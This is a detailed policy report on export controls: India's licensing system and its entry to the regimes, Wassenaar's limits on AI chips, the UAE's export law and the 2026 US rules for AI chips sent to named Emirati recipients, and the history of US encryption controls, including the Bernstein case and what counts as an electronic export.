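India divides licensing by type of item, as South Korea does. The Department of Atomic Energy licenses nuclear materials, the defence ministry licenses munitions, and the Directorate General of Foreign Trade licenses everything else on the list. The directorate also chairs a working group of 13 ministries and organisations, which meets monthly.

Members of the group have 30 days to comment on an application. If they stay silent, the application goes to the monthly meeting for a decision. If the group defers a case and all the agencies later agree, the chairman can issue the licence at once and report it to the next meeting. A similar rule could have helped Ukraine's commission, where applications piled up between meetings.

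India's working group also considers the receiving country's export controls, roughly as supplier states once considered India's.

### From COCOM to the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the regime most relevant to AI chips because its dual-use list covers electronics and computers. It replaced COCOM, the Western embargo committee set up in 1949. COCOM's 17 members agreed in November 1993 that its East-West focus no longer made sense, and they closed it on 31 March 1994. Until Wassenaar replaced it, they kept using COCOM's lists as national controls.

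Russia joined the talks on a successor to COCOM in September 1995. In July 1996, 33 states, including South Korea and Ukraine, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement. COCOM's only purpose had been to restrict exports to a particular group of states, but the rules in the new arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) state that it is not directed against any state or group of states.

Members make a political commitment to control everything on two common lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods. An exporter breaks the law only if its own government has put the item into national law. In a footnote to the 2015 edition of the documents, Russia and Ukraine describe the list as a reference list to help in selecting goods. France had its name removed from that footnote in 2009.

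Each government also decides alone whether to grant a licence. If a member refuses to license the sale of an item on the "sensitive" part of the dual-use list to a buyer in a non-member state, it should tell the other members within 30 days, or 60 at the latest. Another member may still undercut the refusal by approving an essentially identical sale, but if it does so within three years, it has to tell all the members within the same time limits. For less sensitive dual-use goods, members report only the total number of refusals, twice a year.

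The members take all decisions by consensus, including decisions to change the lists or to admit a new member.

### What an applicant needs beforehand

The Wassenaar rules list several things that members consider when a state applies:

- whether it produces or exports arms or industrial equipment;
- whether it uses the Wassenaar lists as a reference for its national controls;
- whether it follows the other regimes' lists and guidelines and adheres to the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons;
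- whether it has "fully effective export controls".

A state without a control system fails the last test, and probably the second. There is no observer status that would let it learn the work first. Non-members can get advice. In June 2023, for example, officials from more than 26 of them attended a technical briefing in Vienna, according to the Permanent Mission of India to the United Nations' *Report of India on the implementation of Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2023). But a state must build its control system before it can join, and must find the staff, the law and the money for it elsewhere.

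Members have not always applied the standard strictly. Ukraine became a founding member in 1996, when its arms sales were still unchecked. The founders presumably wanted the large arms exporters of the former Soviet bloc as members. A small state that applies today can't count on the same leniency.

The criteria also made it possible to admit India, which has never signed the NPT. Members weigh them as factors, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes the NPT requirement as belonging to the treaty or acting in accordance with it. India could argue that its export policy was in accordance with the treaty.

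### Three admissions and one refusal

India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016 as its 35th member, eleven years after aligning its missile list with the regime's. Joining the Wassenaar Arrangement took more preparation, because SCOMET did not yet cover the ordinary industrial and electronic goods on the Wassenaar dual-use list. India added a Category 8 that reproduced those entries to meet the membership criteria, the Deccan Herald reported. It joined on 7 December 2017 as the 42nd participating state. India then joined the Australia Group in January 2018, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*.

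India applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in June 2016, the same month as Pakistan. The Arms Control Association reported that experts saw India's interest in the other regimes partly as a way to strengthen this bid. The bid had not succeeded by January 2026, when the Directorate General of Foreign Trade still listed India as a member of only three of the four regimes. India nonetheless updates its control list every year to match all four.

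The veto explains the difference better than the quality of India's control list does, since India brought much the same system to each regime. Good controls got India considered, but China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and has repeatedly blocked India there. China has no seat in Wassenaar, as domain-b's *India admitted to arms control group Wassenaar Arrangement* points out. Russia does have a seat, and it supported India's entry, as did the United States, France and Germany.

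Membership allowed India to help write the control lists and see other members' notifications, and India chaired the Wassenaar plenary in 2023. The commercial gain is less clear. Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Export Controls* (2025), reports that American exports to India under a dual-use licence come to less than $200 million a year. This may be because most high-technology goods need no licence, but he thinks it more likely that the rules discourage American companies from applying.

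Membership did not settle doubts about enforcement either. According to Indian trade data, exports of computer-controlled machine tools to Russia grew about 500-fold between financial years 2022–23 and 2023–24, presumably from a tiny base. Bhandari thinks India may be a transhipment route for such tools, though he stresses that there is no evidence of India undermining the regimes. The Indian government regards the firms that Washington has sanctioned as innocent because they broke no Indian law or multilateral rule. A regime member can thus keep its commitments and still let through goods that its main technology supplier wants stopped.

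### Adhering without joining

A state can copy a regime's lists and guidelines into its own law without becoming a member, which specialists call unilateral adherence. India does this with the Nuclear Suppliers Group and did it with the missile regime for eleven years. Adherence doesn't give a state the right to join later. China began adhering to the missile regime in the early 1990s, after American pressure and sanctions, and strengthened its rules in 2002. When it then asked to join, several members, led by the United States, blocked it because they doubted that China would enforce its controls.

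For a small country that imports AI servers and re-exports a few of them, adhering to the regimes' control lists is still clearly a better first step than seeking membership. The lists are public, so the country can copy them without permission. It may not qualify for Wassenaar, whose first criterion is whether an applicant produces or exports arms or industrial equipment. A supplier deciding whether to release chips will care more about whether local officials can stop a shipment than about whether their government is a Wassenaar member. India made its gains of 2008, 2010 and 2015 as a non-member, though it was an unusually important one.

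A country outside the Wassenaar Arrangement would most miss the information on refusals, which members share confidentially. A small licensing office would benefit greatly from knowing that another government had already turned down a buyer. A bilateral agreement with the main chip-supplying country could provide some of this information, and that country would have good reason to agree because it is worried about the same chips.

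A state that adheres to the regimes also has to keep updating its own control list, because the regimes revise theirs regularly. It accepts definitions that it had no part in drafting, which is a real loss of control, although a newcomer without chip engineers would have had little to contribute.

### Where the Wassenaar lists fall short on AI

The Wassenaar lists are a poor guide to which AI chips to control. The arrangement has long measured computers by "adjusted peak performance", which counts calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI models mostly use much shorter numbers. Two servers with the same total processing performance can therefore fall on different sides of a Wassenaar threshold if one is faster at calculations on the longer numbers.

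India's list suggests that the gap in the Wassenaar list is real. India already had the Wassenaar items in Category 8, but it put AI chips above a threshold of total processing performance in Category 7, which it had held in reserve. It probably would not have needed a separate entry if the Wassenaar list had contained one it could copy. *SCOMET Update* (Majumder and Srivastava, 2025), a law-firm note, places the chips in entry 7A302, in force since 23 October 2025. The same category covers quantum computers and chipmaking equipment.

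AI software is even less covered. Wassenaar controls some software, including encryption and intrusion tools, but has no general entry for AI models. The new Indian category does not fill this gap, since the software that Majumder and Srivastava list under it is for running etching equipment, extracting data from electron microscopes and controlling quantum computers. The Ministry of External Affairs' *SCOMET List* (2025) also exempts software and technology in the public domain, so even a broad reading of the list would probably not cover a model that anyone may download. A state that copied both the Wassenaar and Indian lists would therefore control the chip but have no specific control on model weights.

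All 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, must agree to any update of its control lists. Many of the others have been trying since 2022 to keep advanced electronics away from Russia, so it has an obvious motive to refuse. CNS, a non-proliferation research centre, argues in its guidance that the presence of rivals undermines the regimes' response to risks posed by their own members. But the deliberations are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how many proposals Russia has blocked. CNS also blames bureaucratic hurdles for the lists falling behind the technology, and these hurdles would remain if Russia left.

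### Matching national controls

Some states have therefore stopped waiting for consensus. They agree informally on what to control, and each then adds similar entries to its national list, so no single state can veto the arrangement. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an early deal of this kind in 2023, covering chipmaking equipment. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department applied the method more widely. It introduced controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking items, with a licence exception that eased trade with countries that had adopted equivalent rules.

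The EU expanded its dual-use list in 2025, and the United Kingdom and Switzerland have also added to theirs. Majumder and Srivastava present India's Category 7 as part of this trend, but it matches the European additions more closely on quantum technology than on AI chips. They write that the European additions centre on quantum computing and semiconductors, while the American controls also cover advanced computing and certain AI-related items. India's threshold for AI chips follows the American approach.

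Matching controls have no secretariat, no agreed text and no duty to report refusals. A company that two governments treat differently has no body to complain to. The controls can also diverge, since each state is free to change its entry at any time.

### Supplier clubs and coalitions

Many states outside the regimes have seen them as clubs of suppliers that decide what everyone else may buy. Some Southeast Asian governments once called the controls discriminatory, and China complained of double standards. The history of the Nuclear Suppliers Group supports these complaints. France became a member without having signed the NPT, as Seminar's *India's approach to global export control regimes* notes. ThePrint describes China's admission in 2004 as a political decision that overlooked its proliferation record in the 1980s and 1990s. India is still not a member, although its control list is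 aligned with the group's.

Defenders of the regimes argue that suppliers have to coordinate, because a control by one of them achieves little if the others sell the same item. Wassenaar is also formally open to any state that meets its criteria, and non-members can use its lists for free. These are good arguments for the lists but weaker ones for the admissions process, because the charge of favouritism will remain credible as long as one member can keep out a qualified applicant without giving a reason that others accept.

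Coalitions with matching controls face a different complaint, that they bypass the regimes and lose what made the regimes acceptable. Bhandari explains that India joined the regimes because their rules do not target particular countries, which suits its policy of strategic autonomy. Recent American-led groupings have tried to keep technology among partners or away from Russia. India has declined to follow one of these, a 39-country coalition against Russia. Bhandari also notes that American controls have kept growing since officials promised to restrict only a "narrow slice of technology". A state that matches them may therefore be committing itself to future controls as well.

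Supporters can reply that requiring consensus with Russia would prevent any timely controls on AI chips, and that a state can copy another country's control entry without adopting its foreign policy. India's Category 7 defines chips by their performance, and India still decides which buyers get a licence. The supporters' position seems stronger to me, provided the copying state keeps that decision. A small importer that depends on one country for its chips may control little more than the wording of its list.

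## The United Arab Emirates: a law passed under threat of trade restrictions

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) belongs to none of the four regimes, but since July 2026 it has been in the group of countries that get the easiest American export terms. In 2007 American officials threatened tougher terms because smugglers were using Emirati ports to supply Iran and other buyers. The UAE passed an export control law that August. Its record since then is a fair test of whether pressure from a supplier produces a working system or only a statute.

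### Smuggling through Dubai

Dubai was useful to smugglers because goods sent through it made two journeys under different laws. A European exporter's papers named a buyer in Dubai, so any check by the exporter's government was on that buyer. The second journey, to Pakistan or Iran, began under Emirati law, and the UAE had no general export control law until 2007. Free trade zones kept the stopover cheap. When the Fujairah zone opened in 1987, companies there paid no import duty on goods for re-export and did not need a local owner, according to the *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology* compiled by the Wisconsin Project, an American non-proliferation group.

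The chronology describes two cases from 1985. Employees of the German firm Leybold-Heraeus made parts for uranium enrichment that went to Dubai through Switzerland and France. French investigators reportedly believed the parts were meant for Pakistan. The dealer Alfred Hempel also sent India 6.8 tons of Soviet heavy water through the UAE. India could have used it to start its Dhruva reactor, which was closed to international inspectors.

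A. Q. Khan's network, which sold Pakistani enrichment technology, used Dubai to procure goods and meet customers. In 1987 his associates reportedly met Iranian officials there and offered a phased supply that included drawings of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The network came to light in early 2004. The Wisconsin Project (2007) told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that Khan had moved his goods mostly through the UAE and that diversions there were continuing.

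### The law of August 2007

The Wisconsin Project was commenting on a BIS proposal for a new category of countries of diversion concern. BIS had published criteria for choosing the countries, and the Project urged it to put them in Country Group C of the American export rules. Membership would presumably have meant stricter licensing of American goods, which would have seriously hurt a port that depends on re-exports.

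Chris Padilla, then the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, made the threat more direct in a speech. He complained of an "alarming lack of export oversight" in the UAE and warned of unspecified measures if goods kept reaching Iran and Syria through its ports, according to Business Recorder's *UAE tightens control on export of military goods*. On 31 August 2007 the Emirati president issued Federal Law No. 13. BIS does not seem to have carried out the threat. Just before the upgrade of July 2026, the UAE was in Country Group B, which brings some benefits, and in two parts of Group D, which restrict trade related to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons.

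Export Law Blog's *UAE Responds to U.S. Pressure and Adopts Export Laws* attributed the law to American pressure, and the timing supports that. But the United States had also spent several years helping the UAE develop such a law, with training and technical advice, and Resolution 1540 had required one since 2004. The threat probably explains why the UAE passed the law in 2007 better than why it wrote one at all. The blog also treated Iran's angry reaction as an implicit admission that military and dual-use goods were reaching it through the UAE. That inference is weaker, since Iran also bought a great deal of ordinary merchandise in Dubai and may have feared losing that trade.

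### From the statute to a permit

The law let the authorities ban or restrict the import, export or re-export of any commodity for reasons of safety, health, the environment, natural resources, national security or foreign policy, according to *UAE President issues Law on commodities subject to import and export control* (2007), a report by the state news agency, WAM. Violators faced up to a year in prison and a fine. That is a light sentence for shipping centrifuge parts, though the UAE Embassy's *Export Control & Combating Terrorist Financing* calls the law stringent and its penalties stiff.

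The law was due to take effect a month after publication, before officials had finished the rules for applying it. On 24 and 25 September 2007, American officials held a workshop for Emirati officials, some of whom were drafting the implementing regulations. According to a US diplomatic cable, published as Scoop's *Cablegate*, the Americans urged the UAE to align its control list with the EU's. The UAE therefore had a statute and some kind of list, but exporters trying to comply that autumn would have had no settled procedure to follow. The Cabinet formed a body to help implement the law only after it was passed.

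A committee eventually took charge of most permits. BIS's *United Arab Emirates Export Control Information*, which dates from the committee's time, describes a system with three licensing authorities, much like India's and South Korea's. The nuclear regulator licensed nuclear items, the defence ministry licensed military ones, and the committee handled other strategic goods and dual-use chemicals. Traders needed authorisation to import or export anything on the four regimes' lists. This requirement also applied in the free trade zones, so a company could not avoid the law by renting a warehouse there.

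The UAE controlled transit much more narrowly, requiring consent only for goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. This requirement covered the Khan network's trade in enrichment parts, but a container of AI servers that changed ships in Dubai would not have needed consent.

Exporters also had trouble finding out what the UAE controlled. In *UAE Export Control Commitment Commendable*, Bashar Malkawi praises the country's efforts since 2007 but argues that it should do more, starting with a public control list. Without one, officials can decide after the fact whether a shipment needed a permit.

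The UAE replaced the 2007 law with *Federal Decree-Law No. (43) of 2021 on the Goods Subject to Non-Proliferation*. The detailed procedures are in a 2024 Cabinet resolution, according to ATB Legal's *UAE Sanctions and Export Controls*. As in 2007, the statute came first and the working rules later, though earlier regulations may have covered the three years between. The Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation now issues the permits. It works with the individual emirates' customs authorities, a Dubai security regulator, the central bank and others, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Navigating Export Controls*.

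The UAE seems to have taken the American advice of 2007, since the control list that Al Tamimi & Company describe has the same headings as the EU list for Category 8 (marine) and Category 9 (aerospace and propulsion). The list ends with a Category 11 for "national controlled commodities", where the UAE could put AI chips, much as India used its spare Category 7. However, the new law may be a less natural basis for controlling chips than the 2007 law, because its title refers to non-proliferation, while the 2007 law expressly allowed restrictions for foreign policy reasons.

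### How far pressure worked

Under this pressure, the UAE issued its law less than six months after the Wisconsin Project's letter. The regulations, the permit authority and a control list modelled on the European one took longer, and American threats were probably not enough to produce them. As in South Korea, the government also developed its own reasons for having export controls. In 2019 it consolidated many of its defence assets under a state-owned group, EDGE, whose tasks include finding foreign partners (Morgan Lewis, *Overview of the UAE's Export Control Regime*, 2020). Such partners share designs more readily when export controls protect those designs.

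The evidence on whether the system stops shipments is poor. In July 2026, BIS called the UAE a regional leader in implementing strategic trade controls but gave no figures for refused permits, seizures or prosecutions. BIS was defending a decision to relax its own rules at the time, so its praise is not independent evidence.

American officials have also continued to find problems in the UAE. In September 2025 BIS added 32 entries to its Entity List of foreign parties it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy, and two were in the UAE (*Additions and Revisions to the Entity List*, 2025). Two is a small number for such a large trading centre, and a company can be listed without breaking Emirati law, but the entries suggest that the United States was not relying on the Emirati authorities alone.

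The UAE case suggests that pressure can produce a statute within months, and that years of pressure, combined with training and a domestic motive, can produce a licensing office. The case does not show that the office would catch a determined smuggler.

### Chips by named recipient

The UAE's wish to buy AI chips gave the United States a new source of influence. In May 2025 the two governments made a technology cooperation deal covering AI and semiconductors. BIS turned part of the deal into regulation on 10 July 2026, with a rule published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule took the UAE out of both parts of Group D and added it to Country Group A:5, whose members have the widest access to licence exceptions. A licence exception lets an exporter ship a controlled item without applying for a licence if the shipment meets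 set conditions.

Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the rule widens access to licence exceptions and leaves the licensing requirements in place. Some press coverage wrongly described the change as making military goods, satellites and advanced computing hardware licence-free for the UAE. For AI chips, BIS kept the licence requirement for the country as a whole and waived it for recipients it had approved by name. The table shows how the rule treated different recipients. Its third column concerns Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception that covers many military and dual-use goods.

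| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes |
| G42 and Core42, Emirati AI companies | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes |
| MGX, an Emirati company | Licence needed, with favourable review | No |
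| Any other company | Licence needed | No |

The approval given to government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or contractors. An unlisted company can ask BIS to add it to the list. The commerce secretary then consults the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, weighs American interests and the applicant's compliance record, and decides within 30 days. The Emirati Executive Office has no formal part in the decision.

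Suppose a trading company in Dubai buys the forty AI servers for a customer. If the customer is G42 and no one else will use the servers, the supplier needs no American licence, even if the trading company is not on the list. The supplier does need a licence if the customer is a small local data-centre firm. G42 cannot freely pass the servers on to that firm later, because American law treats a transfer within the UAE much like an export.

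The rule does not cap the number of chips that an approved recipient may buy. Without a licence requirement, BIS also needs another way to impose conditions such as guards, staff restrictions or regular inspections. The July rule contains no security standard for data centres. It gives no addresses for G42 and Core42, so the public list does not tie their chips to particular buildings. BIS or the two governments may have agreed such terms separately with the companies, but outsiders cannot tell from the rule what those terms are or who enforces them.

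BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and says it works closely with the local authorities to monitor sensitive American goods. This is more useful for counting servers in a known data centre than for finding out which remote customers are using them.

G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approval, which expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS does not explain in the preamble what becoming a U.S. company would involve. The deadline suggests that BIS would rather bring the main Emirati buyers under American jurisdiction than depend on Emirati law to supervise them.

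### The November rule and the UAE

In November 2026 BIS issued a broader rule on AI chips and the remote use of their computing power, and law firms disagree about what it means for the UAE. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a new licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) lists only Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The passages on new country requirements in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also list only those five countries.

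The official summary in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the same five countries as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the UAE is not among them. Holland & Knight may still be right, because BIS could require a licence for the UAE without putting it in the diversion group.

The July rule suggests why BIS would have needed to do so. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, points out that BIS wrote the UAE into the regulation for only one class of chips. For the other class, which includes the most powerful chips, BIS only stated in the preamble that it would keep enforcing an existing worldwide licence requirement for the UAE. The November rule abolished that worldwide requirement. Since the UAE had already left Group D, the requirement for the most powerful chips would have lost its legal basis unless BIS wrote the UAE into the new text.

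Holland & Knight's account is therefore probably correct about the result, but calling the requirement "new" is misleading because exporters already had to follow it. The other firms may have left it out because it continued existing policy. Exporters should rely on the operative wording in the amended section 742.6 of the export regulations, not on any of the summaries.

If Holland & Knight are right, the rules are stricter for the UAE than for Malaysia in one respect and looser in another. In Malaysia, any company headquartered in the United States can receive the chips without a licence if the supplier reports the shipments. In the UAE, an American company has to be on the approved list or belong to a company that is. But the Emirati government and two Emirati companies are also exempt, and the five countries have no equivalent exemption.

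Under the July rule, listed entities remain subject to American restrictions based on how an item is used and by whom, even after approval. These include the November rule's limits on renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, so those limits should apply to G42 as well.

### Whether an agreement can replace domestic controls

The case for relying on a bilateral agreement is mainly practical. A few large companies probably buy most of the advanced chips that enter the UAE, so American officials can cover much of the trade by vetting them. The United States already has the chip engineers that a new licensing office would struggle to hire. Washington can also punish a company that diverts chips by refusing to sell it the next generation, which would ruin a cloud business. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has argued that the UAE's new status will strengthen AI security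 (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has an obvious interest in the decision, but the argument is reasonable for a company that expects to buy chips for years.

The agreement does not work against a shell company set up to resell one shipment, the kind of trader that made Dubai notorious. Such a company does not care whether it can buy again, so it will not apply for approval. American law forbids the resale, but American officers have no power to search a warehouse in Dubai or arrest its owner. Emirati customs officers and police have that power, but they can use it only if the resale is an offence under Emirati law.

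The other objection is that the agreement depends on politics. BIS justified the July rule by citing the UAE's export controls, its cooperation with the United States against Iran, including its role in a recent American operation, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. A future administration may value these things differently. The approval of G42 and Core42 already has an end date. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that they were the only Emirati companies on the list, so it would have none if their approval lapsed. BIS also warned in November that it might downgrade countries that tolerate evasion of its rules, a threat much like the one of 2007.

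Although an end date is partly a weakness, it forces American officials to review the two companies again and gives the companies a reason to behave well until then. This helps the United States more than the UAE, which gains no experience of judging chip exports while Washington makes the decisions.

A bilateral agreement can therefore replace a licensing office for large sales to known companies, at least while both governments want it to, but not customs checks or local penalties. The UAE has an advantage over most new entrants because it already has an authority that issues permits and a category for national items. If it listed AI chips in that category and required consent for their transit, its own officers could stop the forty servers in Dubai even if the trader had never heard of the American list.

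## Encryption software: export controls on what can be copied

Customs officers in Dubai could hold forty AI servers if Emirati law required it, but software can leave a country without passing through customs. The United States spent most of the 1990s trying to control exports of encryption software, which makes messages unreadable to anyone without the right key. It gave up most of those controls in 2000 but kept, and later refined, its legal definitions of an electronic export, which other states can adopt.

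### Encryption as a munition

The US government classed encryption software as a munition because its intelligence agencies depended on reading foreign communications. The Ninth Circuit appeals ruling *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) quotes a senior State Department official who argued that the spread of encryption would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their messages. The classification meant that exporters needed a State Department licence, as they would for weapons.

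In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary users encrypt their email. Copies spread through American networks that foreigners could also reach, and people abroad were soon using the program. Federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

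The rules also required a licence to export encryption code on a floppy disk, but not on paper. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a later version from printed pages and turned it back into a working program. The government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, but American rules still exempt printed books of encryption code.

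### Bernstein and code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether the export controls required him to have a licence to publish it. Officials answered that he needed one for the program, for a paper on the method and for a set of instructions in English. They later dropped the claim about the paper.

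Snuffle filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything by itself, because Bernstein had left out the hash function, a component that turns any input into an output of fixed size. American rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, and he wanted to show that a few pages of code could turn a hash function into encryption software.

Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a district court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. That December President Clinton moved the licensing of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The new rules were still stricter for encryption than for other software. Posting encryption software online counted as an export, and the usual exemptions for software already public or available from foreign suppliers did not apply. Officials had 90 days to decide a license application or refer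 it to the president, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision.

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority objected mainly to the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse any export that seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the rules provided no narrower test, firm time limit or judicial review. The judges held that this amounted to unconstitutional censorship of scientific writing before publication. They stressed that the holding was narrow, and they expressed no opinion on object code, the compiled form that a computer runs.

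The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, thought that source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and that most people who obtained it wanted the machine and had no interest in the ideas. A district court in Ohio had taken a similar view in 1998. Nelson was probably right about most users, but his argument applies poorly to Bernstein's program, which was incomplete.

The court later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the district court. That same month, another appeals court reversed the Ohio decision and held that source code is protected speech.

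A state that wants to license software can still learn from the majority's complaints, even if its constitution protects speech less strongly. Deadlines, written criteria and a right of appeal would have resolved most of those complaints.

### What changed in 2000, and why

The Commerce Department relaxed the rules in January 2000 and again that October. Anyone could then export published encryption source code to most countries after notifying the government (BIS 2002). Companies could do the same with products whose keys were no longer than 56 bits, or 64 bits for mass-market products. There are 256 times as many possible 64-bit keys as 56-bit keys. Companies could export retail products with longer keys to most countries after a government review.

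The October rule, published in the Federal Register (2000), removed a 30-day waiting period for the European Union and eight other countries. A BIS chart from the following years excludes seven countries, including Iran and North Korea. It also shows that many non-retail products still needed a licence if the buyer was a government outside the favoured group.

Neither foreign availability nor the difficulty of enforcement explains when the government relaxed the controls. Congress had recommended as early as 1969 that licensing officials consider whether buyers could get the same product elsewhere, according to *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions*. But in 1996, when PGP had already been abroad for five years, the Commerce Department deliberately withheld the foreign-availability exemption from encryption. Foreign supply made the controls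 less useful but didn't force the government to end them. As for enforcement, free software was about as hard to stop in 1991 as in 1999.

Bernstein's court victory better explains the timing of the relaxation, which the White House announced four months later, in September 1999. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) had predicted that the ruling, if it stood, would force the administration and Congress to rethink their whole approach. A law review note, *First Amendment Freedoms*, credits the ruling with changing the debate.

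However, the relaxation also freed finished products that companies sold as object code. The judges had ruled only on source code, so commercial pressure more likely explains this part. The National Association of Manufacturers and a coalition of Silicon Valley software companies had supported Bernstein in court. The October rule also made sales to Europe easier in the year that a new EU dual-use regulation took effect, which suggests that the US government did not want American companies to face stricter rules than their European competitors.

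The timing and scope of the rules suggest that litigation was the main cause of the changes for source code, and commerce the main cause of the changes for products. The availability of encryption software abroad and the ease of copying it must have strengthened both the legal and commercial arguments.

### When a file counts as an export

American law now defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", according to BIS's *Part 734*. Emailing a controlled file abroad or uploading a readable copy to a foreign server is therefore an export. Sending the file from one foreign country to another is a re-export.

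Making a file available can also count as an export, even if nobody has downloaded it. Under the American rule, which covers certain encryption software, a person exports the software by putting it on a website that foreigners can reach, unless the code qualifies as published or the person takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers. The EU's dual-use regulation is broader, covering any controlled software or technology that someone makes available electronically to people outside the EU.

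The UK government's guidance *Exporting military or dual-use technology* treats an employee who opens the company's controlled technology while travelling abroad as having transferred it to that country, even if the employee does not intend to show it to anyone. Reading a controlled document over the telephone to someone abroad, or sharing it with them on screen, is also a transfer.

The United States also controls disclosure within its borders. An engineer in California who shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague has made a "deemed export" to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Letting the colleague see it on a screen may be enough. Object code is exempt from this rule, presumably because a person can run a compiled program without learning how it works. British controls do not depend on nationality in this way, and transfers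 within the United Kingdom need no licence unless the technology is for weapons of mass destruction abroad.

Passwords and decryption keys need their own rules because a person can release a file by sharing one, without sending the file itself. BIS requires the same authorisation for sharing a password as for releasing the file, if the person sharing it knows that this will lead to an unauthorised release.

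Using a program on someone else's server without receiving a copy may not count as an export. The British guidance describes a company that lets customers use controlled design software over the internet without downloading it. This use needs no licence, but the data it produces may need one. A foreign customer who rents a computing cluster is in much the same position.

### Encrypted storage on foreign servers

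Companies often keep files on servers abroad without intending anyone there to read them. The American rules say that storing or sending controlled software or technology in this way is not an export if it meets four conditions:

- the material is unclassified;
- end-to-end encryption keeps it unreadable between the sender and the intended recipient, and no third party receives the means to decrypt it;
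- the encryption meets a US federal standard or is at least as effective;
- nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

A cloud provider that holds the keys, or decrypts files to scan them, breaks the second condition. Ryan Heidorn, a cybersecurity compliance expert, warned about this in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Be Very Careful of Misusing New End-to-End Encryption Carve-Out* (2020), when discussing the matching rule for military data. He said that true end-to-end encryption is probably harder to set up than companies expect.

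The EU has no equivalent rule. Its regulation covers electronic transmission to destinations outside the EU, but leaves unclear whether an unreadable copy on a foreign server counts. Industry has sought clarification since at least DIGITALEUROPE's *Export Controls Tech Transfers* (2021), which called the definition ambiguous. The trade association's *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025) would not treat encrypted material as an export as long as its content stayed indecipherable.

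AmCham EU's *Export controls in the context of cloud computing* (2025) also asked the Commission to settle who the exporter is. These groups represent companies that would benefit from a looser rule, but the ambiguity is real, and a file could need a licence in one member state but not in another. The Commission began evaluating the whole regulation in June 2026, with a public consultation due to close on 15 October, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026).

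Under the British approach, neither encryption nor the location of the server affects whether a transfer needs a licence. A company may keep naval gun designs on a foreign server without a licence if only staff in the United Kingdom can open them. If someone abroad is going to read them, the company needs a licence for that person's location. The server provider's maintenance staff do not count as recipients if the company has protected the files from them, for example by encrypting them.

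The British rule would probably suit a small licensing office better than the American one. Officials applying it need to ask who can open the file and where those people are, and a company should be able to answer from its own records. To apply the American exemption, they would also need someone who can judge whether a company manages its encryption keys properly.

### Published and mass-market software

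Export controls usually exempt software and technology that anyone can obtain. In the United States, an unclassified file counts as published once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example on an open website. The British test is similar. Copyright does not matter, but the file stays controlled if access requires a password or membership, or if the supplier decides who gets a copy.

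Under this exemption, a company may need a licence to email a design to one foreign customer, yet can usually end the American control by publishing the design. The usual defence is that no state can recall a public file, and that companies rarely give away valuable secrets. The second point, which *Exporting military or dual-use technology* also makes, holds less well for someone like Zimmermann, who wanted his program to spread.

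Governments can withhold the exemption from particular files. The United States, for example, still controls certain files that are ready for a machine tool or 3D printer to make a gun, even when they are posted online. This lets prosecutors charge violations, but it does not recover copies already made.

Published encryption source code is now outside American export controls. Its author has to notify BIS only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", according to the regulation on BIS's website. A compiled program is also outside the controls if its source code qualifies.

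A separate exemption covers mass-market products, which anyone can buy through ordinary retail channels and whose encryption the user can't easily change. The exporter classifies the product and reports it to BIS, or asks BIS to classify it. If the exporter then offers it as a free download, BIS treats it as publicly available. The EU also exempts mass-market encryption, and Baker McKenzie reports that the Commission has published guidance on the exemption. Without such an exemption, a licensing office would have to deal with every phone and web browser.

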